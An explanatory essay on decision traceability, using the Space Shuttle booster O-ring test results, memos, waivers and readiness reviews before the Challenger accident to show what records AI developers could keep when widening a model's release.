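# Decision records from pilot to deployment: what the Space Shuttle's O-ring files show and what AI developers could record

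## What is decision traceability, and how does a pilot become a deployment?

Decision traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records made at the time, what an organization decided, who decided it, on what evidence and with what exceptions. It matters most for risky systems, such as new drugs, aircraft or software, that a developer tries on a few people before somebody permits wider use. If the wider use leads to harm, investigators need to know why the permission looked reasonable when it was given. The memories of the people involved are unreliable because they now know how things turned out.

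The decisions about the Space Shuttle's booster seals are unusually well documented. NASA and its contractor had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings in the booster joints. On January 28, 1986, one joint leaked and the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident then gathered the memos, test results and review papers and questioned the people who had written them. Companies that build AI face similar decisions whenever they open a new model to more people or let it do more on its own.

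### What the term covers

Decision traceability is about being able to find out who agreed to a decision, which results that person had seen, and whether anyone objected. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle refunds for 500 customers for a month and then opens it to all five million. The bank may have a log of every refund, a technical description of how the developer trained the model, and a tool for explaining why the agent turned down a particular customer. An investigator with all three might still be unable to find out those facts about the decision to expand.

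Writers on AI often use "traceability" to mean tracing how a system came to do something. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent that reads files and operates software tools, defines it as the ability to reconstruct how an agent's output or action came about, including the inputs, memory, tool calls and "intermediate decisions". Those decisions are steps in a computation, and a good log captures them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader sense, common in legal and policy work, of tracing a system's behavior back to design choices, data and responsible parties. This sense is closer to decision traceability because it includes people, but it still starts from something the system did, and a permission to release needs a record even if the system never misbehaves.

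Traceability also gets mixed up with explanation. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) proposes a "health check" for organizations that merges traceability with comprehensibility, meaning whether anyone still understands what the whole system does. It argues that both rest on the same organizational competence. That may be true, but a team can understand its system well and keep no record of why it shipped. The similar-sounding term "decision provenance", from Singh, Cobbe and Norval, is different again. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), it means tracing the data that flows into and out of decisions across connected algorithmic systems.

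### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of decision traceability is requirements traceability, the systems engineering practice of following each requirement forward into design, code and tests, and backward to the need behind it. NASA still requires it for software. Under *SWE-052*, a project manager must maintain two-way links between software requirements and, among other things, the hazards they relate to, the tests that verify them and the "non-conformances", where the software falls short. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a technical definition that goes further, in which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". In ordinary use, though, a requirements trace shows that a part failed its test but not who chose to go ahead anyway.

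Software engineers have a lighter tool for recording reasons, called the architecture decision record. The programmer Michael Nygard proposed it in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) to help newcomers to a project, who can only blindly accept or blindly change a choice that puzzles them. Each record is a text file of one or two pages on a single decision. It has a title, the context (the competing pressures, in neutral language), the decision, its status, and its consequences, including the bad ones. Teams number the files in sequence and never reuse a number. If they reverse a decision, they keep the old file and mark it as superseded, because it is still useful to know what they had decided.

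The evidence for this was only a few months of use and good reports from the six to ten developers who had rotated through the projects, but the format caught on. In *Architecture Decision Record*, the software writer Martin Fowler recommends considering short records outside software as well, and notes that Nygard did not invent the decision log. The format needs additions for a risky system because it has no place for dissent or for the name of whoever approved the decision. A fuller decision record is a dated document that states one decision, its evidence, the alternatives, the objections, any conditions and the person responsible.

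The computer scientist Joshua Kroll links traceability to accountability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the word "traceability", derived software requirements from them, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools available to meet them. In Kroll's account, traceability means establishing how a system worked and also how people created it and for what purpose, which ties the technical records to "the decision processes underlying" them.

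A traceable decision can still be a bad one, because a manager can approve something reckless and document it perfectly. Azarang separates traceability, which concerns how things relate, from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step, and points out that only a test of justifiability can return a "no". With the record, somebody else can see that the decision was reckless, perhaps in time to stop it.

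### Why the step out of the pilot is the one to record

A pilot is a trial of a system in real use, with limits on its users, duration or permitted actions. It is meant to inform the scaling decision, which is the later decision about whether to use the system more widely. Before the pilot starts, a careful developer sets exit criteria, which are the conditions the system must meet before anyone widens its use. Without them, it is easy to call any result good enough.

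Scaling up a system increases its use before there is any new evidence about how often it fails. If a system fails seriously in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of getting through *n* independent uses without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves reasonably open, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. So a pilot of 3,000 uses with no serious failure is still compatible with a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean about 3,000 serious failures over three million uses. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that later uses resemble the early ones, whereas pilot users are often volunteers supervised by staff.

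The Shuttle had a pilot phase of four crewed test flights between April 1981 and July 1982, after which NASA declared the system operational. By the same formula, four clean flights leave open a chance of disaster as high as 53 percent per flight. NASA also had years of ground tests and analysis, so this figure is not an estimate of the real risk, but it shows how much of the case for going operational had to rest on those tests. After the loss of a second Shuttle in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003) rejected the label, calling Shuttle flight a developmental activity, "still far from a routine, operational undertaking". In a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the board listed the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational" among the organizational causes of that accident.

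With software, the system a team tested may also differ from the one it releases. An AI system's behavior depends on the model version, its instructions, its tools and its settings, and any of these can change while the code stays the same. Azarang describes one automated release process in which the field meant to identify the tested system was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the process's own checks detected this. A survey in the same paper covered the documentation of 47 platforms that teams use to release software and AI systems, and found none whose default record includes a fingerprint computed from the whole configuration. Sixteen of the 27 platforms built for serving models and agents do assign version numbers, but people can change what a version number refers to. The survey graded what vendors document, so a careful team may keep better records than the default,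 though it would have to set them up itself.

### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters lifted the Shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor managed by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, built their motors in Utah. Each motor was a steel tube about twelve feet across. It arrived at the launch site in four segments filled with propellant, and crews stacked them upright. The bottom rim of each segment, called the tang, slid into a U-shaped channel, called the clevis, on the rim of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap between tang and clevis. Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the O-rings and the burning fuel.

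The Presidential Commission described a seal that was designed to close itself. At ignition, the rising gas pressure would push the putty outward like a piston, squeezing the air in front of it and driving the first O-ring into the gap. This had to happen very early because the same pressure was forcing the gap wider. If the ring moved too late, hot gas could blow past it and burn it. The second ring was a backup.

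Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket, but in the Titan the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the pressure off the seal. The Shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them, so they took most of the pressure. The second ring also let technicians check for leaks by feeding gas through a small port into the space between the two rings. NASA's selection officials had praised this feature in 1973 as a sign of "good attention to low cost", but in 1980 a NASA review committee pointed out that the test pushed the first ring the wrong way, so at ignition the ring had to move back across its groove before it could seal.

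### Criticality labels and readiness reviews

NASA ranked parts by what would happen if they failed. For each part, engineers listed the ways it could fail and worked out the worst result of each. The National Research Council explained in its audit of the process after the accident that a part was Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, or Criticality 1R if it also had a backup (R for redundant). NASA policy was not to fly with such parts, so each one needed a written argument for keeping it and a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement.

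The joint's entry shows how a label can contradict the text beneath it. In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as 1R because it had a second O-ring. Yet the same entry, which the Presidential Commission reprinted, includes a warning that once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, the joint bent, the second ring lost its squeeze, and nobody knew whether it would seal if the first ring then failed. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, told the Commission that, based on that language, "I would call it [criticality] 1." NASA changed the label to 1 in December 1982, after the Shuttle's first five flights. Until then, a manager who read only the labels would have seen a part with a backup, even though the full entry described the problem.

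Permission to launch came through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that climbed the Shuttle's management tiers.

| Level | Who | Part in the review |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, such as Thiokol | Certify in writing that their hardware is ready |
| III | Managers of single elements, such as the booster manager at Marshall | Receive the contractors' certificates and endorse them upward |
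| II | The program manager, at Johnson Space Center in Houston | Receives the certification for every element |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at NASA Headquarters | Chairs the final review, about two weeks before launch |

A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch. It met the day before liftoff to close any open work and hear about new problems. Each tier of review depended on what the tier below chose to report. NASA followed this procedure for Challenger's last mission and held the top-level review on January 15, 1986. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the "several inches of paper" that the reviews had produced.

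### How AI models reach the public

AI developers also tend to widen access in steps. Employees use a new model first, followed by selected partners, such as outside testers and a few business customers. Next comes a limited preview, with caps on the number of users or on permitted uses, and then general release, which opens the model to anyone who signs up. Companies skip or merge these stages, and one model can be at several of them at once. For example, it may be open to everyone for conversation while only preview users can let it operate a computer. Developers publish two kinds of document relevant to these steps. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and which safeguards a given result triggers. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible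 Scaling Policy. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The framework resembles the Shuttle's criticality rules and the card resembles its readiness certificate, except that the developer writes both and no outside body has to countersign them. A developer can report test results fully and frankly in a system card without naming who approved the release or who argued against it.

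### Missing records, or unused ones?

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that "everyone" had known about the O-ring trouble and that the proof was in the Flight Readiness Review record. The Commission found no mention of the problem in the record for Challenger's last mission. Aldrich searched the papers of earlier reviews and did find the damage there. The booster project had quantified it in one review and referred back to that review in a later one. After that, the papers contained only remarks that the damage had happened again and was not a concern. Much of the trace may therefore have existed but either never reached the people who decided or failed to persuade them, so the accident alone doesn't show that informal tests and waivers leave no durable trace. If the records were missing, organizations should write more down, but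 if they existed and went unused, more records would have changed little, and organizations should instead settle who must read a record and what they must do after reading it.

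## What did the O-ring tests show, and where did the results go?

One way to tell missing records from unused ones is to trace each O-ring result to the last document that mentions it. Sometimes nobody wrote the result down. In other cases, an engineer wrote it down but did not send it to the people who needed it, or managers shortened it before passing it to their superiors. Sometimes it arrived almost in full, but nobody acted on it.

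The results concern two kinds of joint. Each booster had three field joints, which connected its four segments, and one nozzle joint, which attached the exhaust nozzle to the lowest segment. The joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Gas damaged the nozzle joints more often, but engineers came to worry more about the field joints, which flexed more under pressure.

### Warnings without a recorded answer

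In September 1977, engineers tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The steel passed. The engineers had also attached instruments to the leak-check port to measure the pressure between the two O-rings. According to the Presidential Commission, the joint's tang and clevis bent away from each other under pressure, though Thiokol had expected them to push together and squeeze the rings tighter. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structures at Thiokol, put the opening at up to 0.052 inch. The joint was stiffer than the case walls on either side, so the walls levered it open when they bulged outward, an effect engineers called joint rotation.

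Thiokol reported the result to Marshall, but the two organizations disagreed about what it meant. Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, quotes Thiokol's final report, which called the test "a complete success" and, in the next sentence, recorded that the joint seals had failed. Thiokol had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and they leaked only in the last few. Its engineers concluded that the cycling had bunched up and cut the rubber, and that a joint that survived so many cycles was sound. They planned to prevent leaks with careful assembly and thin metal shims, and scheduled no further tests to determine how the joint moved.

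At Marshall, the engineer Leon Ray drew the opposite conclusion. In October 1977 Ray listed the options for the joint, marked "no change" as "unacceptable", and judged that redesigning the tang was the best long-term fix. Ray then wrote two memos that Ray's branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the first, from January 1978, they called shims "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". By the second, in January 1979, they had better measurements. During tests on another case, pressurizing oil had leaked past the rings, and the second ring had come away from the metal it was supposed to seal against. Ray and Miller now called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission describes the 1979 memo as the earliest known official document to question whether the joint had a working backup.

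A copy of the second memo went to George Hardy, who ran the booster project at the time. The Commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and Thiokol apparently received neither memo. The file therefore records why Ray objected, but not why Ray's superiors went ahead.

They gave their reasons in interviews after the accident, collected by Dunar and Waring. Eudy, Hardy and others said that they had seen no data showing a serious problem, and that the full-scale ground firings, none of which leaked, outweighed the bad results from the pressure tests. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said that the center did not consider itself expert in solid rockets and so had relied on Thiokol. But the firings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because engineers crawled inside each test motor after assembly and packed extra putty into the gaps, which left the putty in better condition than in a motor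 built for flight.

Nobody seems to have silenced Ray, who told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that anyone could pick up the phone and disagree. The engineers also stopped short of recommending that the boosters be grounded. Miller recalled that when a concern got no response, "you don't push the point".

In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, Precision Rubber Products in Tennessee and Parker Seal in Kentucky, and asked them about the risks. Eudy went with him to Precision, where officials said the gap was larger than any they had dealt with. One of the two companies also told Ray that the ring was doing more than it was designed to do and that NASA should consider a different type of seal. The Commission attributes this advice to Precision, while Dunar and Waring attribute it to Parker, which supplied the Shuttle's rings. Ray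 wrote a memo about the visits that month. There is no record that anyone told Thiokol, the company that could have changed the design.

The dispute that began with the 1977 test was still unresolved eight years later. In a plan dated August 30, 1985, Thiokol noted "conflicting data" on how far the field joints opened and proposed a "referee test" that both sides would accept. The test was not finished when Challenger flew. Ray's idea of a redesign made some progress. In 1982 NASA chose a lighter booster case whose joints had a steel lip to stop the rotation, and in July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 steel segments with the same feature. At that time NASA expected to need another 27 months to bring the feature into use.

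### What nobody wrote down, or logged

The NASA committee that criticized the leak check in 1980 also doubted that the second O-ring was a dependable backup. Yet its members wrote in the same report that they understood "from a telecon" (a telephone conference) that the second ring was mainly there to test the first and that "redundancy is not a requirement". Hardy told the Commission that this was "totally foreign" to him, since the design did require a backup, and that he did not know who had been on the call. If the committee believed what it heard, it no longer had reason to treat a doubtful second ring as a defect. Nobody can now check who told the committee this or on what authority.

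The committee also asked for more tests, including full-scale firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F and a pressure test with one ring removed. NASA replied that tests already done or under way met the intent of these requests, and that its specialists had found the safety factors adequate. The committee accepted this. Joint temperatures in the seven ground firings up to then had ranged from 40 to 84°F without damage, but these were the motors with the extra putty.

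The first O-ring damage in flight came in November 1981, on the Shuttle's second mission, STS-2. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring of a field joint on the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch, almost a fifth of the ring's thickness. No field joint eroded more deeply before the Challenger accident. The design allowed for no erosion. Engineers found a hole about as wide as a pencil in the putty, blamed it on heat and humidity during assembly, and expected to solve the problem by refrigerating the putty beforehand. Marshall did not enter the damage in its Problem Assessment System, the database for tracking hardware problems. No presenter raised it at any level of the Flight Readiness Review for the next mission.

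Still, Marshall did tell Headquarters about the damaged ring. Dunar and Waring cite a letter that its booster office sent on December 9, 1981. The Commission's source for the discovery is a memo that James Abrahamson, of Headquarters, wrote the day before to James Beggs, the head of NASA. Beggs later said that he had had "no specific concerns" about the joint, the rings or the putty. The news thus seems to have reached the top of the agency within a month, but the letters did not require anyone to act. If the problem had been given a tracking number, engineers would have had to report on it every month until a review board agreed to close it. Instead, according to the Commission's flight-by-flight history, the damage first came up in a readiness review on March 2, 1984, eight flights later.

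### A leak check that caused damage

The putty could also make the leak check unreliable by hiding a faulty O-ring. According to *Casing Joint Design*, part of the U.S. House of Representatives' investigation of the accident, the putty behind the first ring might hold the test pressure even if the ring was not sealing, and the joint would pass. NASA and Thiokol therefore raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 100 and then to 200, which was enough to blow a hole through the putty. At 200 psi a joint could pass only if the ring itself was holding, but at ignition the hole let a narrow jet of hot gas through to the ring.

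The damage became more common as the check pressure rose. In the nozzle joints, the Commission found O-ring problems on 12 percent of flights at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. Field joints had one problem in the first nine flights, before their check went to 200 psi in early 1984. The Commission's table lists field-joint damage or heating on six of the fifteen later flights, or 40 percent. That is a large increase, but less than the Commission's text suggests, which says more than half of those flights had field-joint erosion or escaping gas.

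These are small numbers (the 88 percent is seven flights out of eight), and the putty changed as well as the pressure. In the summer of 1983 NASA switched to a new putty that was harder to pack and protected the rings less well. Some people at Marshall suspected that cause and effect were reversed, and that gas leaking past a ring was making the holes. Irving Davids, a Headquarters engineer, reported their view in a July 1985 memo, which the Presidential Commission (the Rogers Commission) reprinted in its *Report to the President* (1986).

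Engineers had put the suspected link in writing early. In February 1984 Miller called the leak check's possible effect on the putty an "urgent concern". That April, Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded that the higher pressure might be making erosion more likely. When the Commission asked Russell about the rise in damage, he replied, "We realized that." Managers kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each ring could hold. This trade could have been sensible only if somebody had compared the two risks. According to Dunar and Waring, nobody did even a simple statistical analysis of pressure against damage.

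### How much erosion was too much?

In February 1984, gas eroded an O-ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint on the same flight, each about 0.04 inch deep. At the reviews for the next flight, Thiokol and Marshall argued that some erosion was acceptable. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring in either kind of joint. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in the motor. Headquarters approved the flight on this basis.

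The margin was 0.095 minus 0.090, or 0.005 inch, which is less than 6 percent of the predicted erosion. Lawrence Mulloy, who had replaced Hardy as booster manager, nevertheless described the margin to the Commission as wide, "a factor of two and a half". He was comparing the 0.125 inch missing from a ring that had still sealed with the deepest erosion so far in a field joint, the 0.053 inch from STS-2. But STS-2 was only the worst case in a limited number of flights, and Thiokol thought erosion could reach 0.090 inch. Against 0.090, even a limit of 0.125 leaves a margin of 39 percent.

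It is also unclear when Thiokol established the 0.125-inch figure. In an exchange about the 1984 reviews, Mulloy agreed that it came later, from hot-gas tests. But the Commission also found a 0.125-inch test in the papers for the sixth flight, in early 1983, a year before managers relied on the 0.095 figure. There may have been two tests.

All of these calculations assumed that the first ring would seal, so the margin never applied to the most dangerous case, in which it failed to seal. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April, and found that the first ring had eroded by 0.171 inch. This was nearly twice the predicted maximum of 0.090, more than the 0.125 at which a ring had held, and more than twice the 0.070 that Thiokol's newest model allowed. The second ring had sealed but had lost 0.032 inch. Mulloy explained that the prediction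 covered a ring that seals, where the gas fills a small space and then stops flowing. Here the first ring had apparently never sealed, so gas kept rushing past it.

Marshall placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint and looked for the cause. Its engineers decided that the 100 psi leak check was too weak to reveal a bad ring, and that a 200 psi check would prevent a repeat. At the Level I review on July 2, 1985, Mulloy presented the problem as closed. The Commission noted that nobody at the review mentioned how far the damage exceeded the 0.070 prediction.

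Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the 200 psi check. He was partly right, because the stronger check would catch a ring that could not seal at all. But it pushed the first ring the wrong way, so it could not show whether a good ring would move back in time at ignition. In an interview two years after the accident, Mulloy said that if there had been a "fatal error" in the engineering, it was accepting the damage on 51-B.

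### Eighteen pages become one chart

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at about 53°F. Gas eroded the first ring in two field joints and left soot behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, said the grease between the rings was "blackened just like coal". Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a full history of O-ring erosion at the next readiness review. Thiokol supplied it and, for the first time, named cold as a factor, writing that "low temperature enhanced probability of blow-by" (gas escaping past the ring).

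The Commission's history of the reviews shows what happened to the analysis over the next two weeks.

| February 1985 | Meeting | Material on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Booster board, Marshall | 26 charts, with low temperature in the conclusions |
| 12 | Shuttle Projects Office, Marshall | 18 pages, with low temperature still in the conclusions |
| 14 | Center board, Marshall | One sentence |
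| 21 | Level I, Headquarters | One or two charts, with nothing on temperature |

The Commission's main report lists one chart at the last meeting, but its appendix lists two. Mulloy told Level I that the damage was an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", and cited the review for flight 41-C. That review took place in March 1984, ten months before the cold flight, 51-C, so it contained nothing about the effect of cold on that flight. NASA had officially stopped counting on the second ring for redundancy two years before Mulloy spoke.

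Some shortening was inevitable, because each higher board had more hardware to cover. Mulloy also had a technical reason to leave temperature out. Dunar and Waring report that he disputed the link with cold because rings had been damaged on warm days too. Thiokol recommended flying, and described the weather before 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. But a short summary could still have mentioned that Thiokol suspected cold and Mulloy disagreed. Without that sentence, the officials at Level I had no way of knowing about the dispute. Robert Crippen, an astronaut who attended, recalled that the damage "wasn't considered that much of a big deal".

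Payload problems kept 51-E, the mission under review, from flying. The reviews for the flight that replaced it did not revisit the damage on 51-C.

### Cold rubber and a memo to the vice president

Thiokol then tested the effect of cold. In early 1985 its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as a joint opens, and checked whether the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

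A booster joint has much less time than that. Thiokol estimated that the second ring would seal if it was needed in the first 0.17 second after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 second. The test clearly showed the effect of cold, but it measured only the rubber's own springiness. In a motor, the gas also pushes the ring into place, so 2.4 seconds is not how long a joint would leak on a warm day.

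Thiokol's test report is dated June 3, 1985, and Russell sent the results to Marshall on August 9. In the same letter, he assured Marshall that Thiokol had no reason to suspect that the first ring would fail after ignition. When Thiokol presented its work on the seals to Marshall on September 10, it discussed the springiness of the second ring but did not mention temperature. Engineers asked for more of these tests that month. In a log entry of January 13, 1986, Boisjoly noted that the tests were now due later in January. The temperature data came up again on January 27, the night before the launch.

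Boisjoly had meanwhile written to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. In the memo, dated July 31, 1985, and reprinted in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, he warned that what happened to the nozzle joint on 51-B could also happen to a field joint. Whether the joint held would then be "a jump ball", and the result could be "loss of human life". He added that Thiokol had formed an unofficial team on July 19 to solve the problem, but that nobody had published the memo defining it and the team was already "essentially nonexistent". Boisjoly's manager signed the memo to Lund to show his agreement.

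Lund announced an official task force on August 20. The memo may have helped bring this about, though a briefing at NASA Headquarters the day before may have mattered as much. The task force had five full-time engineers, and by October its members were complaining of delays, which they blamed partly on paperwork. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager involved in the work, opened his weekly report with "HELP!" and wrote that the group was producing "more instructional paper than engineering data". Dunar and Waring report that no Marshall official saw the task force members' warning memos, although Marshall's engineers knew about the delays and offered to help. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

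### The briefing that reached Headquarters

Headquarters learned of nearly all of this history on August 19, 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall gave the briefing that Davids had recommended in his July memo. Their 55 charts covered every known case of erosion. They reported that 5 of 111 first O-rings in field joints had eroded, and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They still rated the field joint the "highest concern", because its second ring might not seal if the first one leaked, while they expected the second ring in a nozzle joint to hold. They wanted changes to the field joint "as soon as possible", but concluded that it was "safe to continue flying" as long as every joint passed the 200 psi leak check, was clean, and squeezed its rings enough.

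The important omission concerned temperature. Dunar and Waring write that Marshall "evidently" told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Thiokol had sent Marshall the cold-ring results ten days earlier.

The briefing did not cover temperature, but the Commission later judged it detailed enough "to require corrective action prior to the next flight". That flight launched with the same joints eight days after the briefing. After the briefing, Mulloy asked Headquarters to close its April 1984 request for a review of the seals.

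Dunar and Waring think the Commission oversimplified this history. In their account, Marshall's managers had studied the joint, sincerely believed it was safe and told Headquarters so. The August briefing supports the claim that they told Headquarters it was safe. To ground the Shuttle, an official would have had to overrule the people who knew the joint best. The Commission also judged the charts after the accident, when it was obvious which ones mattered.

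But an attentive official could have questioned the conclusion using the presenters' own material. The presenters had said that a field joint might have no second seal, and on 51-B a first ring had just failed in a way that nobody had predicted. The count of 5 rings in 111 made the problem look rarer than it was, because every flight had six field joints. Counted by flight, erosion had affected at least one field joint on 4 of the 18 missions whose boosters NASA had recovered. Another report on the seals would not have changed much, because Headquarters had no rule for how much damage would stop the flights.

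After August, briefings again covered the O-ring problem in less detail. In September and November, Mulloy told Level I that new erosion was within past experience. In December he reported "No 61-B flight anomalies", although gas had eroded both nozzle joints on that flight. On January 15, 1986, at the final review for Challenger, he reported no anomalies on flight 61-C, which had launched three days earlier. Its boosters turned out to have erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Mulloy later explained that because NASA had accepted the risk of erosion and expected it, "it was no longer considered an anomaly".

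## How did waivers keep the Shuttle flying with a known fault?

Two NASA rules should have stopped the flights before anyone at Headquarters had to judge a chart of eroded rings. One required the joint to have a working backup, and the other required engineers to deal with serious damage before the next launch. Managers waived both rules. Different people approved the two waivers, more than two years apart, and the records of them are very different.

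### The joint loses its R

The backup rule, dating from June 1977, required nearly every Shuttle subsystem to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that one failure could not prevent the crew from ending the mission successfully. The booster joint, rated Criticality 1R, met this rule while NASA counted the second O-ring as a backup.

Leon Ray and other Marshall engineers had argued for years that NASA should not count the second O-ring as a backup. Ray told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had "sort of a gentleman's running battle" with Thiokol over how far the joint opened. In 1982, high-pressure tests of the O-rings and tests of a new lightweight motor case persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right. On December 17, 1982, Marshall changed the joint's label to Criticality 1. The new entry listed the result of a leak as the loss of the mission,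 vehicle and crew.

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the retention rationale, the required argument for keeping the joint, on December 1. He had to show that the joint was safe with only one working ring, and he cited the Titan rocket's record, leak checks, burst tests of the motor case and ground firings. Much of this evidence was weaker than it looked, because the Titan's joint had better insulation, the Shuttle's rings had leaked in the 1977 burst test, and the ground motors had extra putty.

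McIntosh also cited early measurements from the lightweight case, in which the joint had moved by only 0.030 inch. He concluded that this movement "will not unseat the secondary O-ring at operating pressures". If he was right, the joint still had a backup, and nobody needed to justify flying without one. McIntosh later told the Commission's investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." He had hoped his test data would restore that classification.

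### What the managers thought they were waiving

Without the R, the joint broke the 1977 rule, so managers at Level II in Houston and Level I at Headquarters waived the rule in March 1983. They did so outside the formal Program Requirements Control Board, although representatives of the board signed the waiver. The signers seem to have understood the waiver differently from how it read.

Glynn Lunney, who managed Level II at the time, told the Commission he had assumed that "there really would be redundancy most of the time". He thought the second ring would fail only if small variations in the parts' sizes all added up the wrong way. William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, said this sounded almost contradictory, since NASA had removed the R because it could not rely on the second ring.

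Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, believed the joint would lack a backup only if the parts fit badly and the first ring also failed after about the first 0.17 second, when the joint had already opened. George Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy shared this view. Mulloy told the Commission that, based on measurements of the parts, the second ring had kept its squeeze in every field joint flown so far except one, on STS-4.

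This was an arguable engineering position, and it explains why managers kept citing redundancy for a part that officially had none. But the Commission found no mention of it in the waiver or in the Critical Items List, NASA's register of such parts, so anyone who later wanted to check the position against new evidence would not have found it there.

The position also depended entirely on the shape of the parts. In 1982 and 1983 nobody considered whether a cold ring would spring back quickly enough to follow the moving metal. Even a joint with perfectly sized parts might lose its backup on a cold day. Thiokol's tests in 1985 showed how slowly a cold ring recovered. The results should have raised doubts about the waiver, but it did not include the assumption they had undermined.

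### The signature before STS-6

Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at Headquarters, approved the waiver on March 28, 1983, and STS-6 lifted off on April 4. The Commission described the gap as less than one week, though these dates are exactly a week apart. Arnold Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who were involved in the Houston review of the waiver, said NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

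The timing supports Aldrich and Kohrs. STS-6 was the first flight after Marshall changed the label, so it was the first launch that the 1977 rule would have blocked. It was also the first to use the lightweight case. Still, Weeks may have been honest about his own reasons. He said that he had signed because of the 1980 committee review of the motor and that people in the program considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

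The 1980 review that Weeks relied on was a poor basis for the waiver. The committee had finished its work two years before the tests that led Marshall to remove the R, and it had also expressed doubts about the second ring.

Some senior people apparently never learned of the change. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission's staff that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on starting a redesign immediately. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal". Some Thiokol engineers and officials also said nobody had told them about the new label or the waiver. But the Commission found the signature of Thiokol's operations manager at Marshall among the approvals, and concluded from the distribution lists that Thiokol had apparently received copies.

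Several Thiokol and Marshall documents that tracked the erosion also still labeled the field joint 1R long after the change. In early 1984, after gas damaged two joints on flight 41-B, Thiokol told Marshall that new measurements showed the second ring would stay in place and was an adequate backup. Keith Coates of Marshall reported to Hardy that Ray disputed Thiokol's numbers. The engineers were still arguing about whether the joint had two dependable rings a year after NASA had decided, on paper, to fly with one.

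That March, George Morefield, chief engineer at the contractor United Space Boosters, also questioned the comparison with the Titan. He wrote to Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure, but he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, especially since its second ring might sometimes not work fully. He recommended a panel to study the putty. He was directly challenging the retention rationale, which had used the Titan's record as evidence, but the Commission describes no attempt to reconsider that rationale.

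### A constraint that one manager could lift

The other exception followed the nozzle-joint damage from flight 51-B, which Thiokol discovered in June 1985. Bob Lindstrom of Marshall had sent out guidelines in September 1980 that made any open problem with a part rated Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R a launch constraint. Engineers had to either resolve the problem with a measure to prevent it from happening again or have enough reason "to conclude that this problem will not occur" on the next flight.

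Taken literally, this rule should have applied to the field joint from February 1984, when Marshall opened a problem report on the damage from 41-B. But somebody had entered "none" under "launch constraint". According to an entry from March 1984, erosion might happen again but was "not a constraint to future launches" because of the calculated safety margin. Lindstrom had allowed an exception for problems that would not recur, but Marshall was now making one for a problem that might recur because it considered the problem harmless.

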